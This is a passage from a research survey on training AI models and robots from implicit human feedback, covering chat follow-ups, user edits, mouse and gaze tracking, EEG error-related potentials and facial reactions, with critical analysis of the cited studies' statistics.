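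Li and colleagues try to separate the two uses. Their system splits each message into parts and checks, for each part, whether every good answer to the original request would need to satisfy it. In real conversations, about 19% of the parts were such requirements, 43% were optional refinements, and 38% gave no reliable direction. The system trains the requirements into the model's default behaviour, and a separate component determines when a refinement applies. Training on real chats raised one 14-billion-parameter model's score on an instruction-following test by about 3.8 points and left its score on a test of knowledge and reasoning almost unchanged.

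### Learning from hindsight

Classifying messages and rewriting answers both introduce mistakes. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) avoids both steps by using self-distillation, in which a model learns from what it would have done had it known more.

The model receives a conversation, x, and writes an answer, y, one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word). The user replies with a message, o. The software then gives the same model the conversation again, this time with the user's reply included as a hint, and calculates how likely it would now be to write each token of its original answer. It doesn't write a new answer. The training signal for token i is the logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities:

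A(i) = log [ P(token i, given x, o and the earlier tokens) / P(token i, given x and the earlier tokens) ]

Training reinforces tokens that the reply makes more likely (positive A(i)) and discourages tokens that it makes less likely (negative A(i)).

In the researchers' example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants the answer "YES or NO". The model says yes but adds that water is wet, so the user repeats the instruction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hint raises the probability of "YES" from 0.80 to 0.88 and lowers the probability of the comma after it from 0.60 to 0.06. The signal is log(1.1), or about +0.1, for "YES" and log(0.1), or about −2.3, for the comma. Training therefore keeps the "YES" and discourages the model from continuing. A thumbs-down on the whole answer would not show which part was wrong.

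Kleine Buening and colleagues trained several small models on 14,000 WildChat conversations that earlier researchers had selected for signs of feedback. They also trained one model on 14,000 conversations chosen at random. The table shows the scores for two of the models.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B, before | After selected chats | After random chats | Qwen3-4B, before | After selected chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
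| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 | 37.9 | 46.1 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 | 81.9 | 83.2 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (maths and coding) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 | 9.0 | 7.8 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 | 58.1 | 58.0 |

General requests and instruction-following improved in all three runs, while maths and coding got slightly worse in two of them and knowledge barely changed. This would make sense if follow-ups are mostly about format, tone and ignored instructions. However, LLM judges scored AlpacaEval and ArenaHard, so those results carry the same risk of rewarding style. Li and colleagues also compared self-distillation with their own method on a benchmark with simulated users. Self-distillation had little effect, with one model's average score rising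 from 49.2 to 49.6 and another's falling from 49.8 to 48.7.

The method depends on the model understanding the follow-up, and it seems to ignore irrelevant ones. When a user received a draft email and then asked for 27 times 4, the signal was close to zero throughout the draft. Some changes of topic even produced a weakly positive signal. So if the man with the headache accepts the twelve tablets and asks about something else, training will not correct the wrong dose and may slightly reinforce it.

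Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that, under idealised assumptions, the log-ratio summed over the whole answer tracks how good the answer is by that user's own standards. Their proof uses the same exponential model of choice as Jeon and colleagues' framework for robots, so it has the same weakness when users misperceive what they received. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method can't distinguish helpful from manipulative feedback, and that users could gradually steer a model towards misleading or unsafe behaviour.

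### Edits, copies and skips

People who use AI to draft text or code often fix the result themselves. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) suggests that developers can train a model to produce the edited version, treat the edited version as preferred to the original, or use the amount of editing as a negative reward. It argues that edits can be trusted because users have a stake in getting their own work right.

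The amount of editing is a poor measure of how serious an error was. Changing "twelve" to "eight" in the paracetamol answer replaces one word and might prevent liver damage, while turning the answer into a table replaces nearly all of it. The other two methods preserve what changed, but both rely on the edited version being correct. *Actionable Feedback* (2026), a study of edits to AI-drafted clinical documents, cautions against treating all clinicians' edits as the truth. It also points out that an influential earlier study of edits used only simulated ones. A real doctor might change a note to suit her own style, or to add something the patient told her that the AI had no record of. She may also leave a sentence unchanged because she didn't read it, not because she approved it.

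Copying is even more ambiguous. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains reward models on clicks, copies and skips, and identifies two problems with this data. It contains no definite negatives, because a user may skip a good answer. Some answers also draw more reactions than others regardless of quality. For example, people have an obvious reason to copy code, but not advice about a headache. The paper proposes a statistical correction for both problems, but it can't detect when someone copied a wrong answer believing it was right. Coding tools also record whether programmers accept or reject a suggestion, which is a somewhat clearer signal because rejection is deliberate.

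### Mouse movements and gaze

Search engines have learned from clicks for decades, but chatbot users seldom have links to click, so some researchers have looked at how people read. In *Seeing Eye to AI* (2025), Lopez-Cardona and colleagues used gaze information to improve a reward model. They also published OASST-ETC, a dataset of eye movements over AI answers, recorded in a laboratory with specialised equipment that ordinary users don't own.

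In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) collected mouse and webcam data from 59 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker picked topics from a list, calibrated the webcam, and spent at least 90 seconds on each topic asking a chatbot at least three questions. In 695 of the 1,336 tasks, two models answered side by side and the worker said which answer was better. The website recorded the mouse position and estimated gaze position about ten times a second.

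The researchers turned these recordings into features such as how far down each answer the worker read and how long they spent on it. They trained a random forest, a simple model that combines many decision trees, to predict which answer the worker had preferred. The random forest was right 64% of the time, while reward models given only the text were right about 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. Its accuracy fell to 63% without gaze data and 61% without mouse data, so the mouse data contributed more. One reason is that people have to scroll through long answers, and the scrolling shows how far they have read. Gaze was more useful for short answers that needed no scrolling.

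The 64% may be slightly too high because Chang and colleagues chose the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the comparisons they later tested the model on. With every feature included, accuracy was 61%, which is still better than with the text alone. Mouse movements also take almost no effort to record.

They also used the predictions to train eight small language models, and had GPT-4.1-mini score the models' answers from 1 to 10. Training on predictions from the text alone raised the average score by 0.12 points, and predictions that used mouse movements but not gaze raised it by 0.35. The predictor that used both was the most accurate at predicting preferences, but training on its predictions raised the score by only 0.19. The researchers suspect that it fitted noise in the gaze recordings.

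These results don't show that mouse movements can reveal errors. The study counted whichever answer the worker preferred as correct, so a predictor with 100% accuracy would reproduce every mistake the workers made. The workers had little chance of noticing mistakes, because the researchers deliberately offered topics that people had heard of but didn't know well. Someone who reads a wrong answer to the end because it is clear and interesting produces the same mouse movements as someone who reads a correct one. To measure error detection, researchers would need to plant known errors and test whether reading patterns change at those points, including when the reader doesn't mention the error.

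A small follow-up experiment came closer to measuring accuracy. Chang and colleagues paid workers to search the internet before rating one trained model's answers to 30 prompts. Training on mouse and gaze predictions significantly improved ratings of overall quality and relevance. Ratings of factual accuracy also rose, but not by enough to rule out chance.

Unlike text-based reward models, mouse and gaze models can only score answers that somebody has already looked at. Chang and colleagues acknowledge this practical limit, and warn that companies might start tracking people's mouse or eye movements without consent.

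### Errors that leave no trace

*Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) is the largest attempt to count unreported errors. It used language models to analyse 100,000 WildChat conversations, and Claude Opus 4.6 classified about 63,000 as containing some kind of failure. In 79% of those, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. The failure was visible in 12%, and 9% were mixed.

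These percentages depend heavily on what counts as a failure and on which users had a chance to complain. About 63% of the conversations contained only one user message, which left no follow-up in which the user could complain. Among the longer conversations, the invisible share fell to 50%. Two annotating models agreed 94% of the time on whether a conversation had failed and how visibly, but both worked from the same summaries of warning signs, which makes agreement easier. They may also have missed plausible-looking errors that left no warning signs, in which case the true invisible share would be higher.

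Potts and Sudhof also had four newer models answer 2,000 of the original requests. Failures fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most were still invisible. The drop is good evidence of progress, but the design almost guaranteed that most failures would be invisible, because no user saw the new answers or could react to them.

The kinds of failure are more informative than the totals. Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can run the code and paste an error message into the chat. Users also know what they asked for, so they can tell when a model ignores a word limit or writes prose instead of a table. And they can correct facts they know, such as their own job title or the plot of a favourite film. In all three cases, the user has something to check the answer against.

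Without such a check, a wrong answer can look like a success. Potts and Sudhof call one common type the confidence trap, in which the model states something false with certainty and the user accepts it, as with the twelve-tablet dose. In another type, the silent mismatch, the model pursues a slightly different goal from the user's, but the answer is plausible enough that nobody objects. This type was especially associated with creative writing. Similarly, a program with a reversed condition may run without an error message. If the consequences appear a week later, the user may never return to the original conversation.

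The most common type was the walkaway, where the user leaves without a solution or a complaint. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) reproduces the definitions and calls this type the hardest to identify, because the only evidence is the missing message. Many satisfied users also leave without sending another message. If the man with the headache gets his table on the second attempt, thanks the assistant and closes the window, the log will contain a complaint about formatting followed by thanks for an answer with the wrong dose.

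## Brain, facial and bodily reactions as feedback

A user who closes a chat without complaining may still have frowned at a bad answer or had a brain response to it. The chat log doesn't record these reactions, but a camera or an EEG headset might. Researchers have mostly tested this using robots. When a robot drops a cup, everyone watching can see the mistake, and the researchers know when it happened, so they know which part of the recording to examine.

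### The error-related potential

According to *Online detection of error-related potentials boosts the performance of mental typewriters*, the error-related potential (ErrP) probably originates in the anterior cingulate cortex, a brain area involved in attention and emotion. The voltage first dips over the front and centre of the scalp, then rises further back. After someone presses a wrong button, the dip comes at about 80 milliseconds and the rise at 200 to 500 milliseconds. When people learn of a mistake from feedback, the main component is a dip about 250 milliseconds later. Watching somebody else make a mistake produces a similar response.

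The response seems clearest when errors are infrequent, so experimenters often control the error rate. In *On Error-Related Potentials During Sensorimotor-Based Brain-Computer Interface*, a stand-in controller operated a spelling program with a fixed 20% error rate, while participants believed their brain activity was operating it. The decoder's average AUC was about 0.7.

Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán reviewed more than a decade of research in *Errare machinale est* (2014) and concluded that decoders can detect an error-related potential (ErrP) from a single event, without averaging over many, despite the noise in the recordings.

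Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, describe how the decoder in Kim's thesis works. In the public dataset they used, 32 electrodes measured the voltage 1,000 times a second.

1. The software keeps only frequencies between 1 and 20 Hz, which removes slow drift and much of the electrical noise from muscles.
2. It recalculates each electrode's voltage relative to a common reference and keeps 256 measurements per second.
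3. It cuts out a two-second window around the moment when the person saw what the robot did. Each window is a grid of 32 by 512 numbers.
4. A small neural network called EEGNet turns the grid into two scores, one for "error" and one for "no error". A standard formula converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Scores of 1.4 and 0, for example, give an 80% probability that the person saw an error.

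The researchers tested the decoder on responses from each of the 12 people in the dataset, after training it only on the other 11. It was right 70–90% of the time for most people, but only slightly better than guessing for some.

### Adding the probability to a robot's reward

A robot that learns by reinforcement often gets a reward only when it finishes its task, and a penalty when it hits something. With such a sparse reward, a robot that never finishes by luck has little to learn from. Engineers can write a denser reward that, for instance, also gives the robot points for staying near an ideal path, but they have to design it for each task. Human brain responses could provide frequent feedback without this design work.

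Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, combined the two sources like this:

total reward = task reward + α × (0.5 − p)

Here p is the decoder's probability that the person saw an error, and α sets how much the brain signal counts. With an α of 0.3, a p of 0.8 subtracts 0.09 from the reward, a p of 0.2 adds 0.09, and a p of 0.5 changes nothing. The earlier study used 1 − p, which is never negative. The two versions differ only by a constant, so they favour the same behaviour if every attempt lasts equally long. But if an attempt ended as soon as the robot succeeded, the earlier version's constant bonus per step could teach the robot to delay finishing.

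Both studies trained a simulated arm to carry an object past obstacles to a goal. The table shows how often it succeeded.

| Reward | Kinova arm, late in 150,000 training steps | Seven-joint arm, 250,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0% | 22% |
| Sparse plus brain signal | 39% | 37% (α = 0.3) |
| Hand-designed | 54% | Not tested |

The brain signal clearly helped the Kinova arm, which never succeeded late in training without it. Kim, Shin and Lee call the result comparable to that of the hand-designed reward. This seems generous given a gap of 15 percentage points, although success also varied widely between runs. The brain signal did not improve path efficiency, which was 59% with it, 60% with the sparse reward and 74% with the hand-designed reward. The researchers respond that short paths weren't the goal, since people prefer a robot to keep its distance from obstacles.

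The right weight is hard to know in advance. The seven-joint arm did best with an α of 0.3. At 0.5, its success rate fell to 14%, lower than with the sparse reward, but it also had the fewest collisions, perhaps because a strong, noisy penalty made it too cautious to finish. The Kinova arm did best at 0.7, the highest weight tested. The weights aren't directly comparable because the tasks and formulas differ, and a developer who copied the best setting from one study could do badly in the other.

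A more serious limitation is that nobody watched these arms. Both studies replayed EEG from the older dataset, recorded while people watched a different robot, and neither paper explains how the software matched those recordings to the simulated arm's mistakes. The results show that a reward with roughly this much noise can train an arm, but not that a person watching the arm would provide such a reward. One training run would also take 83 hours of watching if each of the Kinova arm's 150,000 steps needed its own two-second window of EEG.

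### Brain responses to AI-generated images

*EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied generative AI rather than robots. The interface is intended for people who find it hard to speak or type, for example because of motor neurone disease, but the participants were ten healthy young adults. In each of 130 trials, a participant read a prompt, looked at an AI-generated image for three seconds, and rated it satisfactory or unsatisfactory. The participant then rated the image again, and the researchers discarded the trial if the two ratings differed.

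The best decoder, which other researchers had pretrained on a large collection of EEG recordings, identified the rating correctly 80.68% of the time, with an AUC of 0.88. Guessing would have been right half the time, because the researchers kept equal numbers of satisfactory and unsatisfactory trials. EEGNet, trained from scratch, was right 70.20% of the time.

Discarding inconsistent ratings makes sense for training, because an undecided person gives the decoder no clear label to learn from. But real users are sometimes undecided. If a fifth of their reactions were undecided and the decoder could only guess at them, its overall accuracy would fall to about 75%.

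The decoder might also have picked up brain activity from preparing to press the button, so Zhang and colleagues used only the period from 2.3 to 0.3 seconds before the press. Accuracy peaked between two seconds and one second before the press, then declined. Removing the electrodes over the brain's movement areas made the least difference, while removing the frontal ones lowered accuracy to 75.88%. These results are good evidence that the decoder wasn't detecting the hand movement. However, frontal electrodes also pick up blinks and eye movements, and the processing steps in the paper don't specifically remove them. If people look differently at images they dislike, some of the accuracy may come from these eye signals.

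Five people then tested the complete system. When the decoder estimated less than a 50% chance that the person was satisfied, a language model examined the image and rewrote the prompt, and the generator made a new image, up to five times. With GPT-4o's image generator, people were satisfied with 65% of the first images and 92% of the final ones. Results improved for all seven generators tested.

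These gains may have little to do with the EEG, which determined only whether to try again, while the language model generated the changes. Zhang and colleagues compared the final images only with the first ones, so they can't separate the effect of the brain signal from that of several extra attempts. Triggering the same number of rewrites at random would have let them do this. Comparing the EEG with a "try again" button would also have shown what is lost by replacing a deliberate response with a decoded one.

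### Faces and posture

Cameras are cheaper than EEG caps and people don't have to wear them, though laws on emotion recognition may restrict their use. In 2020, Cui and colleagues introduced the EMPATHIC framework, an early attempt to train AI agents on the facial reactions of people watching them. Much of the later research has focused on the narrower problem of detecting a robot's mistakes.

Since 2024, the ERR@HRI competition has let teams compare their detectors on the same data. The 2024 edition used facial, speech and posture data from 23 people talking to a robotic well-being coach. *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (Parreira, Spitale et al., 2026) released raw webcam video of 45 people watching short clips. Forty clips showed a robot or a person failing, and six showed no failure. The task was to detect from the viewer's face whether the clip showed a failure.

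When the organisers tested their own detector on nine new people, it averaged 50.4% across the two kinds of clip, and guessing would score 50%. It had mostly learned to answer "failure", because 87% of the recordings showed reactions to failures. In a second task, 29 people watched clips that stopped before the outcome, and the detector predicted whether they expected a bad ending, with an AUC of 0.56. Even a perfect score would have shown only what people expected, which could be wrong. Three teams beat the organisers' detector in at least one task, so these figures aren't the best achieved, but Parreira and colleagues don't give the teams' scores.

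Many reactions are ambiguous even to a human observer, so weak detectors are only part of the problem. Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or 'Noise'*, left a coffee-making robot in a university hallway for about three weeks and filmed 49 people using it. People reacted to 42 of its 43 errors. The table compares some of their reactions to errors with their behaviour during the rest of their time with the robot. The two columns count different things, so small differences between them mean little.

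| Reaction | Share of errors | Share of interactions, outside errors |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 60% | 62% |
| Leaning in | 47% | 41% |
| Helping the robot | 44% | 0% |
| Shocked expression | 23% | 3% |
| Grimacing | 21% | 0% |

Smiling and leaning in were common but were almost no help in telling whether the robot had failed. Grimacing was a much better sign, but nearly four in five errors didn't produce a grimace. People also mistook some of the robot's normal behaviour, such as its tight grip on the cups, for errors. Others reacted when the robot got something right that it had previously got wrong. Both make sense if people react to what they don't expect, as they do in the ErrP experiments.

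The reactions also came an average of 19 seconds after the error, though the delay varied widely. By then the robot may have moved on to another step, so a detector could link the reaction to the wrong action.

### Calibration for each person

People differ in how they react, so many systems need examples from each user. *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces* puts the usual calibration time for an ErrP decoder at 20 to 30 minutes, because the decoder needs many examples of both errors and correct actions. Some researchers, including Kim, Shin and Lee, avoid this calibration by training on data from other people.

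Calibrating a detector to an individual seems to help with faces as well. Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025), in *Why the face?*, used neckband cameras to film 25 people from below the chin while they watched videos of robots and humans, some of whom made mistakes. A detector was right 65.8% of the time on people it hadn't seen before. A detector trained on 5% of one person's data was right 84.7% of the time on the rest of that person's data.

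Part of this improvement may disappear outside the laboratory. The researchers chose the 5% at random, so many of the test moments came from the same videos as the training moments, perhaps only seconds apart. A detector could do well by recognising how someone was sitting during a particular video. It would be fairer to calibrate the detector on some videos and test it on others, preferably on another day.

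The same problem affects the highest accuracy among these studies. *Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions* (Liu, Parreira and Ju, 2025) used recordings of 26 people talking to a robot that failed three times in a row. Detectors trained separately for each person were right 93.5% of the time. But the researchers shuffled each person's data before dividing it into training and test sets. All the "no error" data also came from before the first failure, so anything that changed during the session, such as posture, could have helped the detector. When they trained on reactions to the first failure and tested on later ones, accuracy fell to 74.0%. They didn't test the detectors on new people.

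### Why most alarms can be false

Laboratory studies usually make errors common. Calibration sessions for ErrP decoders typically have errors in 20–30% of trials, and Zhang and colleagues used equal numbers of error and correct trials. A useful product makes far fewer errors, so a larger share of the same decoder's alarms would be false.

Suppose a decoder flags 80% of wrong actions (its sensitivity) and leaves 80% of correct ones unflagged (its specificity). If 5% of actions are wrong, 1,000 actions include 50 errors and 950 correct actions. The decoder flags 40 of the errors but also 190 of the correct actions, so only 40 of its 230 flags, about 17%, are right. If half the actions were wrong, 80% of its flags would be right.

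The decoder's probabilities become misleading for the same reason. If 25% of actions were wrong in its training sessions but only 5% are wrong in use, then when it estimates a 50% chance of an error, the true chance is about 14%. Developers can correct for this if they know the real error rate.

A decoder can have high overall accuracy and still miss many errors. *Online Adaptation of a c-VEP Brain-Computer Interface(BCI) Based on Error-Related Potentials* reports that, in a 2012 experiment with a brain-controlled interface, the ErrP decoder was right 96.67% of the time on average but caught only 69.31% of the errors. For one person, it was right 97.74% of the time and caught none of the errors.

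The 2025 edition of the robot competition, *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge* (Cao, Parreira and colleagues, 2025), had realistic error rates. It provided data from almost 16 hours of conversation between 42 people and either a social robot or a voice assistant. One task was to detect when users interrupted to correct the machine, which happened in only 3.33% of three-second windows. The organisers' detector classified 97% of the windows correctly, but a program that never raised an alarm would score about the same. In a simulated live test, the detector caught 29% of the interruptions and raised 97 false alarms. Its scores imply that only about 8% of its alarms were right. For the robots' own malfunctions, which were more common, the figure was about 17%. Two teams beat this detector as well.

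Low precision is less damaging in training than in monitoring, because training can average over many alarms, while someone deciding whether to stop a robot now can't wait for an average. In the example with 80% sensitivity and specificity, a wrong action triggers an alarm 80% of the time and a correct one 20% of the time, however rare errors are. If the robot tries both actions often enough, the wrong one will earn a lower average reward. This helps explain how the simulated arms could learn from mediocre decoders.

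### Repetition, several observers and questions

Using several observers can make alarms much more reliable. The table compares different alarm rules on the same 1,000 actions, of which 50 are wrong. The results hold if each observer's decoder has 80% sensitivity and specificity, and the decoders make mistakes independently.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Errors caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
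|---|---|---|---|
| One observer reacts | 40 | 190 | 17% |
| Both of two observers react | 32 | 38 | 46% |
| At least two of three react | 45 | 99 | 31% |
| All three react | 26 | 8 | 77% |
| At least four of five react | 37 | 6 | 85% |

Requiring every observer to react reduces false alarms but misses more errors. With five observers and a threshold of four, the system catches nearly as many errors as a single observer and raises about 3% as many false alarms. As with complaints from chatbot users, though, adding people doesn't help with errors that nobody notices.

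Showing one person the same action several times would produce the same figures if the responses were independent, but they probably wouldn't be. A mistake is less surprising the second time, so the ErrP may weaken. Anything that causes decoding errors for a particular person, such as a habit of smiling when things go wrong, will also recur.

Different observers are more independent, but they still influence one another. Around the coffee robot, one person's reaction often set off others, and groups produced far more irrelevant talk than people on their own. Stiber and colleagues nevertheless suggest giving more weight to reactions that several people share. In groups, someone also said something useful about the error, beyond the fact that it had happened, for 96% of errors, compared with 15% for people alone.

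An easier way to deal with false alarms is to ask the person whether anything is wrong. In *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions*, Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2025) built a robot arm that monitors its partner's face and speech. If it detects a possible reaction while moving or within three seconds afterwards, it pauses and asks something like "Is everything going according to plan?" If the person says nothing is wrong, the system temporarily becomes less sensitive to facial expressions.

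Fourteen people used this robot, and another 14 used one that relied only on spoken error reports. The robot detected 38.5% of the errors in an assembly task and 53.8% in a packing task from facial and verbal reactions, and people reported the rest. Average detection time fell from 11.2 to 9.0 seconds in assembly and from 6.7 to 4.8 seconds in packing. Participants even liked the unnecessary questions, which made the robot seem more attentive. One participant reported feeling uncomfortable telling the robot it was wrong and relieved when it asked.

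Each person used the robot for only one session, though, and people might tire of the questions over weeks of work. At the rates in the earlier example, a robot would ask 190 unnecessary questions for every 40 useful ones. People also may not know enough to answer correctly. If an assistant asked the man with the headache whether his table of paracetamol doses was all right, he would probably say yes.

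## Whether the brain registers errors that people do not report

Suppose the man with the headache says his table of doses is fine when it contains an error. An EEG recording could help only if his brain reacted to the error anyway. If brains do react to unnoticed errors, EEG could catch more than the 300 errors in 1,000 that users noticed in the earlier example. Several experiments seem to show that brains react to errors people don't report, but most of them used fake faces and voices rather than false statements.

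### Fake faces and voices

In *Are you for real?*, Moshel, Robinson and colleagues (2022) tested whether people can recognise faces made by StyleGAN, an AI image generator. They showed 50 online participants 25 real photographs and 25 realistic fakes, each for a fifth of a second. Participants called 63% of the fakes fake, but also 69% of the real faces, so they were right 47% of the time.

Another 22 people wore EEG caps while faces flashed by at five per second. They had to press a button when a circle on the screen turned red, and they learned about the fakes only afterwards. A decoder trained on responses to other faces could tell real from fake with an accuracy that peaked at 52.1%, about 200 milliseconds after a face appeared. The advantage over guessing (50%) was tiny, but the statistical evidence for it was strong.

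Proverbio and Dosaikina (2026), in *Neural signatures of hyper-realistic AI-generated faces*, used 220 real faces and 220 from a newer version of the generator. A group of 25 students identified only 33% of the AI faces as artificial and 62% of the real ones as real, so they called AI faces real slightly more often than real ones. The researchers then analysed EEG from 26 other people, who were watching for faces with a bluish tint. Their average brain responses to real and AI faces began to differ about 170 milliseconds after a face appeared. Between 250 and 350 milliseconds, for example, the voltage towards the back of the head averaged 5.55 microvolts for AI faces and 4.91 for real ones.

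Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, studied whether people can learn to recognise AI voices. Thirty Mandarin speakers judged whether each of 297 recordings was human or AI. They then listened to about 12 minutes of stories with every voice labelled, and judged another 297 recordings. Their sensitivity to human speech rose from the equivalent of about 58% correct to 61%, but the overall improvement fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057).

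The researchers also measured how closely the EEG followed the changing loudness of the speech. Before training, they found no significant differences between human speech and AI speech at two quality levels. After training, they found differences at delays of about 55, 210 and 455 milliseconds. They concluded that the listeners' brains had adapted to subtle differences that the listeners couldn't yet use.

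People's own mistakes also provide some evidence. In *Neural Bases of Unconscious Error Detection in a Chinese Anagram Solution Task*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2016) found a distinct brain response when people made errors without realising it. However, the response came 300 to 400 milliseconds after the anagram appeared, so it may reflect confusion about a hard puzzle rather than detection of a wrong solution.

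### How much the brain signal adds

A clear difference between average brain responses doesn't show that the brain registers more than the person reports. *Advancing Research on Unconscious Priming* (Meyen, Zerweck and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with newborn babies' weights. Girls weigh slightly less than boys on average, so someone who knows only a baby's weight can guess its sex correctly about 55% of the time. If the same person writes down the weights of 3,000 girls and 3,000 boys, the two averages will differ clearly. The person had the same information in both tasks, but averaging thousands of measurements removed most of the noise.

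In one study of lie detection, people identified liars only 49.62% of the time, but their average reaction times to words such as "deceitful" changed after they glimpsed a liar's face. The original researchers concluded from this change that people detect lies better unconsciously. A later reanalysis used the reaction times to classify each trial as lie or truth and was right 50.6% of the time, not significantly better than the stated answers. Meyen and colleagues reanalysed 15 influential studies of unconscious processing and found hardly any evidence that indirect measures were more accurate than people's direct answers.

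Proverbio and Dosaikina report only average responses, so their results can't show whether EEG would identify an individual AI face better than the students did. Moshel and colleagues report accuracy for individual faces, which allows a rough comparison. Their decoder learned from labelled examples which brain patterns went with fake faces. A program trained the same way on people's answers would reverse every answer, because the faces people called fake were slightly more likely to be real. It would be right 53% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the EEG decoder at its best moment. The comparison isn't exact, because the two groups contained different people and the EEG group saw each face more briefly, but it gives no reason to think that the EEG contained more information than a button press.

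The speech results are also less striking than they first appear. Yang and colleagues tested the EEG differences separately before and after training, but don't report testing whether the differences grew. The study had no untrained comparison group and used new sentences in the second session, so practice or the new sentences could have contributed to any change. A decoder using the pattern of activity across the scalp did no better than chance at telling human from AI speech in either session.

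None of this rules out an unconscious advantage. *Evidence for unconscious priming using a Bayesian single-subject approach* directly compared the two measures in six people responding to briefly flashed arrows, and found an advantage in three of them. But recognising the direction of an arrow is much simpler than recognising a false claim.

### False sentences that readers missed

In *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents*, Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used a task closer to an overseer's work. They studied hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements by AI models. They chose 60 descriptions of photographs written by a small model, and took from each one accurate sentence and one with a hallucination, such as a wrong object or number.

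Each of 27 participants looked at a photograph for six seconds, read a sentence one word at a time, and pressed a key to say whether the sentence matched the photograph. They were right about 84% of the time. The researchers trained three kinds of decoder on the participants' EEG recordings. The table gives the range of AUCs across the decoders, including tests on people who were not in the training data.

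| What the decoder had to tell apart | AUC from one word | AUC from the whole sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations people caught and accurate text | 0.80–0.94 | 0.85–0.98 |
| Hallucinations people missed and accurate text | 0.49–0.53 | 0.49–0.57 |
| Hallucinations people caught and ones they missed | 0.46–0.55 | 0.47–0.51 |

The simplest interpretation is that the EEG revealed a hallucination only when the participant could have reported it anyway. The scores for hallucinations that participants caught are very high for EEG. By comparison, *Electroencephalogram-Based Single-Trial Detection of Language Expectation Violations in Listening to Speech* reports 59.5% accuracy at detecting words with the wrong meaning. The difference is possibly because Zhu and colleagues' participants were actively looking for mismatches, so the decoder may have detected their decision to answer "no", or their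 preparation to press the key, rather than an earlier reaction to the false word.

The scores near 0.5 for missed hallucinations are weaker evidence than they look, because the average participant missed only about 7 of the 60, judging by the accuracy figures for different types of hallucination.

The last row of the table also suggests that the decoders had too little data to learn from. A decoder could tell accurate text from caught hallucinations, so the two produce different brain activity. Missed hallucinations can't match both, so at least one of the chance results, for missed against accurate or missed against caught, must be a failure of the decoder. One decoder trying to separate missed from accurate words identified none of the missed ones, which is what happens when a program learns to give every item the more common label.

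A better use of the same data would be to train a decoder only on caught hallucinations and accurate text, which would give it plenty of examples, and then test it on the missed hallucinations.

### The ambiguous N400

Zhu and colleagues also compared average brain responses, including the N400, a negative wave that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word. It is larger when the word's meaning doesn't fit, as in "He spread the warm bread with socks", an example from *Category Mistakes Electrified*. Words that only look odd, such as those in a larger font, typically don't produce this effect, so the N400 is a natural measure to check for a reaction to false content.

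Hallucinations that participants caught produced a larger brain response in the N400 period than accurate words did. The response to hallucinations they missed did not differ significantly from either. Zhu and colleagues suggest that participants may have registered the conflict subconsciously even when they answered wrongly, because the responses to missed and caught hallucinations did not differ significantly. But the same reasoning would show that participants registered nothing, because the responses to missed hallucinations and accurate words did not differ significantly either.

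The results fit the second reading somewhat better. Over the centre of the scalp, the difference between caught and missed hallucinations fell just short of significance (p = 0.057, corrected for multiple tests), whereas missed hallucinations and accurate words were much more alike (p = 0.90). In the three other time windows, caught hallucinations produced a significantly larger response than missed ones somewhere on the scalp. Missed hallucinations never differed significantly from accurate words.

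The study could still have failed to detect a modest reaction. Zhu and colleagues calculate that they had about an 80% chance of detecting an effect size of 0.462. The effect size is the average difference between two responses divided by the standard deviation of that difference across people. If missed hallucinations raised the voltage by 0.6 microvolts on average, with a standard deviation of 2 microvolts, the effect size would be 0.3, and a study of 27 people would detect it only about a third of the time.

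Having few misses makes this worse, because an average over 7 words is about 2.75 times as noisy as an average over 53. The extra noise makes the results vary more between people, which lowers the effect size even if the brain reaction stays the same. The study is therefore reasonable evidence against a large hidden reaction to missed errors, but weak evidence against a small one.

### Responding to a stimulus without evaluating it

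The results for faces and voices seem to conflict with the results for false sentences, but one explanation fits both. Real faces and voices differ physically from synthetic ones, and the brain processes these physical features whether or not the person uses them to judge what is real. A decoder could therefore detect the features without detecting any evaluation.

Yang and colleagues measured one such difference, finding that the loudness of the human speech fluctuated more strongly than that of the AI speech at rates of 5.4 to 11.7 times a second. In *Human brains implicitly and rapidly distinguish AI from human voices*, a decoder could separate the two kinds of voice within 134 to 176 milliseconds while listeners tried to memorise speakers' names. Basic features of the sound spectrum seemed to drive this result, although the researchers couldn't establish which ones. *Cortical-striatal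 brain network distinguishes deepfake from real speaker identity* similarly found that activity in the auditory cortex, which processes sound, reflected the acoustic pattern of cloned voices.

Proverbio and Dosaikina matched the AI and real faces for brightness, expression and several other features, but the AI faces still differed in the spacing of the eyes. People also rated the AI faces as more attractive (3.12 compared with 2.31 out of 5) and more familiar. The researchers interpret the stronger brain responses as signs of familiarity and attractiveness. If they are right, a developer who treated these responses as suspicion would mistake a favourable reaction for an unfavourable one.

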